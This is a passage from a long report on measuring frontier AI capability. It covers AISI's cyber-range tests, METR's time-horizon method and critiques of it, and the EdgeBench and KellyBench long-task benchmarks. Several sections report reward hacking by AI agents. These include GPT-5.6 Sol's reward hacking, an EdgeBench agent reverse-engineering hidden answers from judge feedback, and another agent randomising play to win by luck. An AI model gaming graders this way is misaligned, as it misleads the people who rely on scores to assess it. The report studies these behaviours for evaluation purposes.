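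The network was small and had no real users. It also had no cloud services, which would have changed the problem, and none of the old, forgotten systems that large organisations accumulate, which would probably have made it easier. AISI turned off one group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.

CNA reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. But the findings may overstate how well the models would do against real companies, because the missing defenders and the configuration error made the test easier than AISI had wanted.

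Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, and he did not conclude that most companies are safe. Infosecurity Magazine adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Haigh also expected open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. AISI had estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, which would mean they match GPT-6 Astra in early 2027. But when AISI measured that gap, open-weight models had not yet matched the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the next gap may be longer.

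### Reinforcement learning on security tasks

In principle, security tasks suit reinforcement learning well. A program can check whether an agent has found the right flag or credential, which gives a verifiable reward, and the training software can copy a simulated network as easily as it copies a code repository.

Training on whole ranges would be much less practical than training on short challenges. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt on Zero Energy, 5.3 million attempts, the number used to train R1-Zero, would cost about $890 million at public prices. GPT-5.6 Sol would also have learned nothing from Zero Energy under GRPO, because it failed every attempt. Training on short challenges avoids both problems, but the model would have to learn elsewhere how to combine its skills over many hours.

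Some of the security training that OpenAI has disclosed limits what its models will do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that new training techniques led GPT-6 Astra to refuse 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards against cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning for Astra's capabilities as a whole, which doesn't show how much of its performance on Zero Energy came from practice on security tasks.

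AISI's results can't settle this either, because they compare finished models. The Meituan team could credit LongCat's gains on tool use to reinforcement learning because it tested the same model before and after that stage. AISI's closest equivalent is its pair of results for two versions of Mythos Preview, which probably came from the same pre-training. Later training is therefore the most likely reason that only one of them finished Cooling Tower. But AISI did not explain what Anthropic had changed, and the extra training could have improved the model's general ability to plan and recover from mistakes rather than its knowledge of security.

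## METR's measure of task length

AISI's time horizons for security tasks follow a method that METR published in March 2025. Researchers had many benchmarks but no good way to compare them. A test easy enough to measure the ability of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, was far too easy for the models of 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, put tasks of every difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to finish them.

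### How METR calculates a horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest were 66 single steps from software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The hardest take many hours. One, which has a 3,000-word specification, requires the programmer to match payments from different time zones and in different currencies without processing any twice. It takes people 23 hours 37 minutes on average, according to Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*.

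METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a 2-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.
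3. An agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens, and a program scores every attempt. People then review the attempts that look like reward hacking and change the scores where necessary.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

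The curve is the same as in the discussion of waves and tides in office work, 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. Difficulty is measured by the logarithm of *t*, so going from 1 minute to 2 minutes increases it as much as going from 1 hour to 2 hours.

METR thinks the human times are probably too long, because a contractor who has never seen a project needs more time than a professional who knows it. But step 2 leaves out everyone who failed, which makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

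### Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks

On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two horizons determine β. At 80%, (27/289)^β equals 0.25, so β = ln 0.25 / ln(27/289) = 0.58. The curve is therefore quite flat, with success falling slowly as tasks get longer and already well below 100% on short ones.

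The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025. He assumed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task takes, much as a radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying. Success then has a half-life, which is the 50% horizon:

$$p(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

Ord found that this formula explained METR's early results surprisingly well, using only one number per model. But for Opus 4.5, it predicts an 80% horizon of 289 × log₂(1.25) = 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27 minutes. The table gives each formula's predicted success rate for Opus 4.5.

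| Human time for the task | METR's curve | Ord's constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks and succeeded more often on long ones than an agent with a constant failure rate would. The most natural explanation is that a task's difficulty for a model depends only partly on its length. Some half-hour tasks require something the model is bad at, and some all-day tasks consist of work it does well. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at a task length of 41 minutes and to 50% at about 3 hours 14 minutes. The second length is 4.7 times the first, whereas a single half-life always gives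 a ratio of 3.1. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 10.7, so its half-life must have varied even more across tasks.

METR's results for GPT-5 support this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around its time horizon, GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would solve only 1 task in 64 on all six attempts. Running an agent several times and keeping the best result would therefore help less than a 50% success rate suggests. Four independent attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time, but repeated attempts are unlikely to help with the third of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

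Errors in the human times could also explain part of the gap. If a task listed at half an hour really takes three hours, an agent's failure on it looks like a failure on a short task, which makes the curve flatter than it should be. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR guessed that correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. For Opus 4.5, that would give a 50% horizon of roughly 202 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 32 minutes. Ord's formula would then predict an 80% horizon of 65 minutes, still twice the corrected value. However, METR could not rule out lowering the 50% horizon by as much as 60% and raising the 80% horizon by as much as 50%, and corrections that large would close the gap. Differences between tasks are the better explanation, but the data don't rule out errors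 in the human times.

The two formulas differ even more at very high success rates. At 99% success, METR's curve would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 7 seconds, and Ord's would give it 4 minutes. Neither figure is trustworthy. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks would ruin the result.

### From the first suite to the ceiling

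The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best at the time, had a horizon of just under an hour.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to reward-hack. The new suite had 228 tasks, and 31 of them, up from 14, were estimated to take a person at least eight hours. METR tested 14 models again, with these results for six of them:

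| Model | Original suite (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | 95% range, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The estimates for old models fell and those for new models rose, so the trend became steeper.

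| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The two figures for the whole period match partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used its old estimates for them in both. METR attributes the steeper recent trend to the new tasks, which probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty. If replacing a third of the tasks can shorten the doubling time by a fifth, the pace of progress since 2023 is arguably known only roughly.

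METR also moved its tests to new software with a different harness. On identical tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The differences for GPT-4o and o3 were statistically significant when METR compared their scores task by task. The horizons of all five models METR compared this way stayed within their original margins of error.

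The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* summarised the new data as showing that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to developers rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing power and could no longer grow faster than the rest.

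To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and by then its suite had few tasks that the models failed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got an estimate of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could say whether progress had sped up or the high estimate was due to chance. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Another weakness was that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

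In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimated horizons for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and reward hacking

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and calculated three time horizons from the same attempts, depending on how it treated those that involved reward hacking. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

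On a 40-hour week, the estimates range from a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks, but the success rates they imply are much closer together. A horizon of 11.3 hours means that Sol succeeds at half of all tasks of that length. If its curve were as flat as Opus 4.5's, a horizon of 71 hours would put its success rate on those 11.3-hour tasks at 75%, and a horizon of 270 hours would put it at 86%. On a flat curve, a modest change in the success rate moves the 50% point a very long way. The two larger estimates are also far beyond 16 hours, the longest length at which METR trusts its tasks, so they come from the fitted curve with no tasks of that length to check it against.

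The lowest figure is the most defensible, because a developer who asked for working software didn't get it from those attempts. It may still understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving the attempts out probably removes hard tasks and makes the model look better, because a model is more likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve. METR did not consider the figures robust.

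METR's reviewers had much less trouble with earlier models, and making corrections was a routine step. For Sol, the reviewers' decisions about cheating affected the result more than anything else in the calculation.

### Horizons in other domains

These measurements all concern tasks in software, machine learning and security. In July 2025 METR applied a simplified version of the method to nine existing benchmarks, which included competition mathematics, science questions, programming contests, video understanding, computer use and self-driving. It had to estimate some of the human times from very rough information, and it treated each individual result as noisy.

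Horizons grew exponentially in most of these areas, but their lengths differed greatly. Models had horizons of roughly one to three hours in mathematics, science questions and programming. For operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, around a minute or two. The horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

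The screen-based results are the most dated, because agents have since improved a lot on OSWorld 2.0. The general finding still matters, because it means that a figure such as "a horizon of 12 hours" is incomplete unless the tasks are described.

Tests that look similar can also give different horizons. The forum post *WeirdML Time Horizons* calculated them for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems:

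| Model | METR's estimate | WeirdML estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 37.7 hours |

The WeirdML figures are three to six or seven times higher than METR's, but they double every 4.8 months, with an uncertainty range of 3.8 to 5.8 months, compared with 4.3 months for METR's since 2023. The similar growth rates are reassuring, though the two suites test many of the same models on similar kinds of work.

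Horizons also depend on whether a model may reason in writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, another forum post, tested the model on short problems without a chain of thought. It estimated a 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. Before Astra, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because the tasks were barely hard enough to measure Astra. It also can't be compared with METR's horizons, which come from agents that reason, use tools and correct themselves.

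### What a horizon does not mean

A horizon measures task difficulty, and the most common mistake is to read it as the time an agent can work by itself. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. The running times of the Bun rewrite and the Zero Energy attacks are therefore not horizons.

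Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which still count as one-hour tasks because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is a long task when each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. By this standard, much of the Bun rewrite was a large number of short tasks. Copies of Claude could translate files in parallel because the old code already determined what each file should do. Sumner's estimate of how long the work would have taken people is therefore weak evidence of the time horizon it required.

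METR compares a horizon of eight hours to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in eight hours without knowing the project. An employee who knows the code base, the customers and last week's decisions gets far more done in that time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a professional's full day of work.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, praised the care that had gone into the tasks and thought the technical paper was mostly responsible, but he objected to the scale. He saw no good reason to equate a problem's difficulty with the time a person takes over it, or to judge a model by the task length at which it fails half the time. He also complained that METR's blog and social media posts had dropped the paper's qualifications, and that others had then gone further. One widely shared prediction was that within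 a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest thinking tasks that take over an hour.

The objection to human time is partly right. The results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 show that when two tasks take people equally long, one can be trivial for a model and the other impossible. But the method only requires that models' success rates fall, on average, as human time rises, and they do. Kwa and colleagues also checked their main result against SWE-bench Verified, which has its own estimates of human time.

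Marcus's objection to the 50% threshold matters more to users than to forecasters. Most employers wouldn't hand over work that comes back wrong half the time, so the 27-minute horizon at 80% success was more useful to them. METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so either can be used to measure the speed of progress.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticized METR's tasks and its sample of people. METR's own paper lists ways in which the tasks differ from real work. A program can score all of them, they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, they seldom limit a resource such as money, and a single mistake seldom causes failure. Witkin added that the human completion times came from a very small sample of METR's own peers. He concluded that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace a large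 share of office workers.

METR accepts most of the first point. Its agents did worse on the messier tasks in its own suite, and its study with the SWE-bench maintainers showed how much a horizon can shrink when people judge the work. The second point affects the horizons more than the trend. If the people METR hired were all twice as fast as typical programmers, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. A biased sample would distort the trend only if the bias differed between short and long tasks. That could happen, since METR had actual times for most of the short tasks and mainly estimates for the long ones.

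Kwa has defended a narrower claim than the one his critics attack. He thinks the important results of the 2025 paper were the horizon's long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the implied date of 2030 for a horizon of one working month (167 hours). He considers the horizon of any particular model much less important. He has said that the team did only enough work to make the main result solid, because writing tasks and timing people are both very expensive, and that the data can't support many finer analyses. He also became more worried as the models approached the top of the task suite.

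He has warned about extrapolation as well. One well-known forecasting model uses a single adjustable number to set whether each doubling is easier or harder than the one before, and changing that number moves the arrival of an AI that could fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050. METR's data fit a steady exponential better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, but they can't show which assumption will hold for horizons that no model has reached. Second Thoughts took the original trend as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of human-level AI, while others took it as support for them. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate what agents do in real research.

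### The November 2026 report

METR's next version tried to address both the ceiling and the complaint about tidy tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new suite, TH2, on 20 November, along with separate tests of judgement. The work concerns skills that could speed up AI research. Two weeks earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined the speed-up itself, which a later section covers.

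According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original. METR estimated how long the added tasks would take people because paying several experts to spend weeks on each of dozens of tasks would be extremely expensive. It had already relied on estimates for most of TH1.1's eight-hour tasks. Errors in human times flatten the curve and push up the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

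On the updated plot, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days), or grows tenfold a year. This doubling time falls between TH1.1's 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The rate doesn't show the slowdown that *Now 10x/Year* predicted, although a single rate fitted to several years of data could hide a recent change.

The faster rate brings Kwa's date forward by about three years compared with the long-run trend. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and 167 hours, or one working month, is 3.8 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach it in the spring of 2027. The 12-hour estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction, which would move the date by about four months or more. A month-long horizon would still refer only to the kind of task METR measures.

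### Work without quick feedback

For the judgement tests, METR chose work from its own field that can't be checked automatically. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Reinforcement learning is difficult to apply to either kind of work. A good evaluation has to measure something that matters, resist reward hacking and still separate strong models from weak ones. Its designer may not know whether it does until somebody has built it and run it on several models. If a METR researcher could judge a design in half an hour, scoring as many designs as R1-Zero made attempts in training would take about 2.6 million hours, or more than 1,300 people working for a year. A language model would be a far cheaper judge, but the philosophy result suggests that it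 would grade arguments poorly.

Newsroom America, summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, makes two claims about the evaluation-design test that are hard to reconcile. It says that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both claims could be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, since a design might be sensible enough to discuss with a colleague without being worth building. Alternatively, the first claim may cover a larger group of models than the second. On either reading, models have improved at this work within a year, and the best are roughly at METR's threshold.

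A verdict like "borderline" also can't be turned into a horizon. METR can say that a model went from 3.6 hours to 12 hours, but nobody has a scale for how far apart two such verdicts are. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that the models fell short on them.

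In OpenAI's internal records, agents also do worse on real tasks than on neatly defined ones. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of employees' research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those taking four to eight hours. These figures imply a 50% horizon of under four hours for OpenAI's own work, while its models passed four hours on METR's tasks around the end of 2025. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about what the gap means. Employees' tasks may depend on context that the agents lack, which better access to files and past conversations could supply. Or they may depend on judgement, which training on checkable answers improves more slowly.

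## Tasks that take many hours, in EdgeBench and KellyBench

A time horizon summarises whether agents finish tasks of a given length. It doesn't show whether they find and fix their mistakes along the way or repeat them until the budget runs out. Two tests from 2026 measure how agents perform during long tasks. EdgeBench gives agents at least 12 hours per task and scores their work throughout. KellyBench has them bet through a football season, with a gain or loss after every day of matches.

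### How EdgeBench works

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, collected 134 tasks for *EdgeBench* with the help of experts in each field. One task is to rewrite the version-control program git in another programming language. Others are to prove a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, write a legal report on a cross-border payment, and program a bot that plays the dungeon game NetHack. According to the researchers' records, the tasks take human experts 57.2 hours on average and up to 320 hours.

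The agent gets two kinds of feedback. In its own sandbox, it can run quick checks, such as tests or a simulator, any number of times. It can also submit its work to a judge, a separate sandbox with hidden tests or grading criteria, which returns a score and sometimes a diagnosis. The judge is slower, and the agent has to wait between submissions. The researchers score a copy of the work at regular intervals, without showing the agent the result, to track its progress between submissions.

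### Scores over 12 hours

Each task is scored from 0 to 100. The table gives the best score a model had reached by each hour, averaged over the tasks. Three runs were planned for each task.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
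| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

These models all came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably score higher. The researchers recorded how long the tasks take experts but gave no expert scores on the same scale, so the results don't show whether 51.3 is better or worse than a professional's work after 12 hours.

Opus 4.8 earned three quarters of its final score in the first two hours and gained only 0.4 points in the last two. Zhu and colleagues found that every model's average followed the curve

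$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\mathrm{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time spent, *S*max is the ceiling, *t*mid is the time needed to reach half the ceiling, and β sets the steepness. METR's curve has the same shape but falls as tasks get longer, while this one rises as the agent gets more time. Opus 4.8's scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours imply a ceiling of about 54, half of which it reached in about 50 minutes. The same curve gives 51.3 points at 12 hours, exactly what Opus scored, and 52.8 at 24 hours. Doubling the length of the run would therefore add only about a point and a half.

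The researchers call this a scaling law and offer a theory to explain it. They treat a task as a network of small pieces of score, where each solved piece helps the agent solve its neighbours. If *x* is the share solved so far, then

$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t}=\beta\,x(1-x)$$

In this theory, progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to be done. The theory may be right, but the fit is weak evidence for it because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39. A best-so-far score can never fall, so an average of 134 of them would look smooth under many theories.

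Scores on a single task often stay flat for hours and then jump, unlike the curve. On some tasks, every model stalls at the same score. In every valid run, all five models scored exactly 15.0 on a task about proving whether certain Turing machines (very simple theoretical computers) ever stop, and exactly 28.0 on a task about pricing insurance. The obstacle in such cases is probably in the task or its scoring, so a longer run is unlikely to help.

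The 12-hour averages also vary by family:

| Family | Tasks | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | 48.5 | 44.3 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| Software | 36 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 54.1 | 50.9 | 43.0 |
| Optimisation | 19 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 21.5 |
| Professional work | 19 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 38.8 | 43.5 | 37.0 |
| Formal proofs | 13 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 40.8 | 24.6 | 14.1 |
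| Games | 8 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 16.9 |

Each task has its own scale, so the higher scores in software don't show that software is easier. The differences between models are more informative. The best model scored only ten points above the worst in professional work but 41 points above it in formal proofs. This is probably because a grader with a rubric gives some credit to a plausible report, while Lean rejects any proof with a missing step.

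Opus's lead in formal proofs comes from missing data. GPT-5.5 has no valid result on three of the 13 tasks, so its average leaves them out, while Opus scored between 98 and 100 on them. On the other ten tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 50.0 and Opus 41.6, and GPT-5.5 scored higher on eight and tied on two.

### Reconstructing a gravitational wave

In 2015 the two LIGO detectors recorded the first gravitational wave ever observed, which came from two merging black holes. In one EdgeBench task, the agent gets the detectors' raw data and has to reproduce the published analysis. Zhu and colleagues describe a 12-hour run by GPT-5.5, without internet access, in which the judge returned a score for each of five outputs.

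| Output | Share of the total | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford waveform | 15% | 95.0 |
| Livingston waveform | 15% | 57.1 |
| Hanford spectrogram | 20% | 42.7 |
| Livingston spectrogram | 20% | 44.7 |
| Speed and separation of the black holes | 30% | 89.0 |

1. The agent first built a rough program that produced all five outputs and scored 42.8. Replacing a noisy estimate of the wave's frequency raised the total to 47.1.
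2. Over the next few hours it split the mismatch in the waveforms into smaller problems, such as timing and the alignment of the two detectors, and searched for a solution to each. Forty submissions brought seven improvements and a total of 52.3.
3. The judge's scores then showed that the black holes' motion was the largest gap. Between the fourth and fifth hours, the agent calibrated the masses in its model, which raised that output from 64 to 89 and the total to 59.7.
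4. For the rest of the run it left the model of the black holes alone and corrected the remaining errors in the waveforms. The Hanford waveform rose from 47 to 95, and the total was 67.0 when time ran out.

Only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. A single pass-or-fail result would not have shown the many failed attempts or that the agent kept what worked.

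The agent's choice of what to work on was weaker. It spent nearly seven hours mainly on one waveform, which added about 7 points. The two spectrograms, worth 40% of the total, finished with scores below 45. Raising both to 90 would have added about 18 points. That may have been too hard for the agent, but it could see from its scores where most of the missing points were.

### Learning the task or learning the judge

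A score can also rise because the agent has worked out how the judge behaves, which Zhu and colleagues saw happen while building the tasks. In a fluid-dynamics task, an agent made more than 400 submissions, used the error that the judge reported for each case to work out the hidden answers, and then submitted a table of them. It scored 1.000, while the best honest solution scored 0.165. In the NetHack task, an agent made its bot's play more random so that one of its 311 submissions would score well by luck. Its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.

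The researchers repaired or removed these tasks, limited submissions, and made some feedback less detailed. Designing feedback usually involves this trade-off, because feedback precise enough to help an agent solve a task properly can also help it reconstruct the answers. The gravitational-wave run may have a mild form of this problem. Fitting a waveform to its remaining error can raise the score without improving the method, and the agent's final program still had no coherent way to process the signal from start to finish.

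### Does the agent learn during the run?

Zhu and colleagues also compared models on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points. The score gain in the first two hours rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Across the best models, it doubled about every three months. They call this gain "learning speed", but a model that writes better code would also gain more in two hours, even if it learned nothing from the feedback.

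A better test is to take away what the agent has learned. On 17 tasks, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 either one 12-hour run or six separate two-hour attempts, of which they counted the best. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best short attempts 36.1, so repeated tries don't explain all of the progress. However, the continuous agent kept its files as well as its knowledge of what had failed, and part of the 6.9-point gain may come from not having to rebuild everything.

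Another experiment suggests that files and notes can hold most of what an agent needs. In the Ralph loop, a fresh copy of the agent takes over at least every two hours, with only the files and a progress log that includes the judge's feedback. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 this way and 42.6 in a single continuing session. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1, respectively. The effect varied widely between tasks, so the small average gains mean little, but starting afresh did not lower either model's average.

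A larger context window also helped. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a window of 1 million tokens than with 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after 12. The gap shrank slightly, whereas it would have grown if the agent had lost something important every time the harness compacted its context and those losses had built up. Forgetting therefore seems to lower the agent's score by a few points early on without disrupting the rest of the run.

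Submitting often was not enough to do well. GPT-5.4 improved its best score with a larger share of its submissions than any other model, but it finished third. The stronger agents kept a working version, changed one thing at a time, and went back to the working version when a change failed. The weaker ones trusted their own quick checks too much, combined unrelated changes, and kept trying approaches that the judge had already shown to be useless.

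### The rules of KellyBench

EdgeBench's judge often tells an agent which part of its work is weak, but in KellyBench an agent sees only whether it won or lost money and has to work out why. KellyBench (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) comes from General Reasoning, a company that builds and hosts environments for reinforcement learning, and it includes three earlier football seasons for training. The company therefore has an interest in showing that current models need more training on long tasks.

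The agent starts with £220 and plays through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, which has 120 days with matches. It gets match results since 1993, detailed player statistics since 2008 and bookmakers' past odds. It can write programs to forecast results but can't use the internet. On each matchday it sees the odds and must place at least one bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or a total of more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It then receives the results and new statistics. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, and one run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000.

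The reward for each matchday is the logarithm of the money after it divided by the money before it. The test takes its name from John Kelly, who in 1956 worked out which stake makes money grow fastest in the long run. For a bet with a probability *p* of winning and a profit of *r* pounds per pound staked, the best stake is the fraction

$$f^*=\frac{rp-(1-p)}{r}$$

In one run by Claude Opus 4.6, the season opened with Burnley against Manchester City. A £1 bet on Burnley would have returned £8, a profit of £7. Those odds implied a 12.5% chance of a Burnley win, at which the formula recommends betting nothing. The agent's forecasting program put the chance at 40.1%, so the formula recommended staking (7 × 0.401 − 0.599)/7 = 31.5% of the money. The agent cautiously staked a quarter of that, £17, and put another £11 in total on a draw and a low-scoring game. City won 3–0 and all three bets lost.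 The agent's money fell from £220 to £192, giving a reward of ln(192/220) = −0.136.

The season ended before developers trained these models, so the models may have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it knew the Burnley score, then that it had to rely on its forecasting model. Grady and colleagues told the agents to bet only by a fixed method or lose all their money, and found no sign of cheating. Undetected cheating would have inflated the agents' results.

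### Every model lost money

The table gives results from five runs per model and one run for each comparison. The last column shows how much worse the model's forecasts were than the bookmakers'.

| Bettor | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets | Forecast error above the bookmakers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | 0.016 |
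| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | 0.080 |
| Football-modelling specialist | +5.1% | – | – | 39 | – |
| AI researcher | −4.3% | – | – | 140 | – |
| Dixon–Coles (a 1997 forecasting method) | −15.4% | – | – | 249 | – |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The results date from spring 2026 and don't cover models from late 2026. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reported on the first version of the test, which covered eight models. Grady and colleagues later dropped three of them, two of which had struggled to use the environment at all.

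The last column explains most of the losses. Suppose a bettor spreads money over the possible results in proportion to its own probabilities *p*, at fair odds that imply the probabilities *q*. If the true probabilities are *p*\*, the expected growth per match is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,q)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

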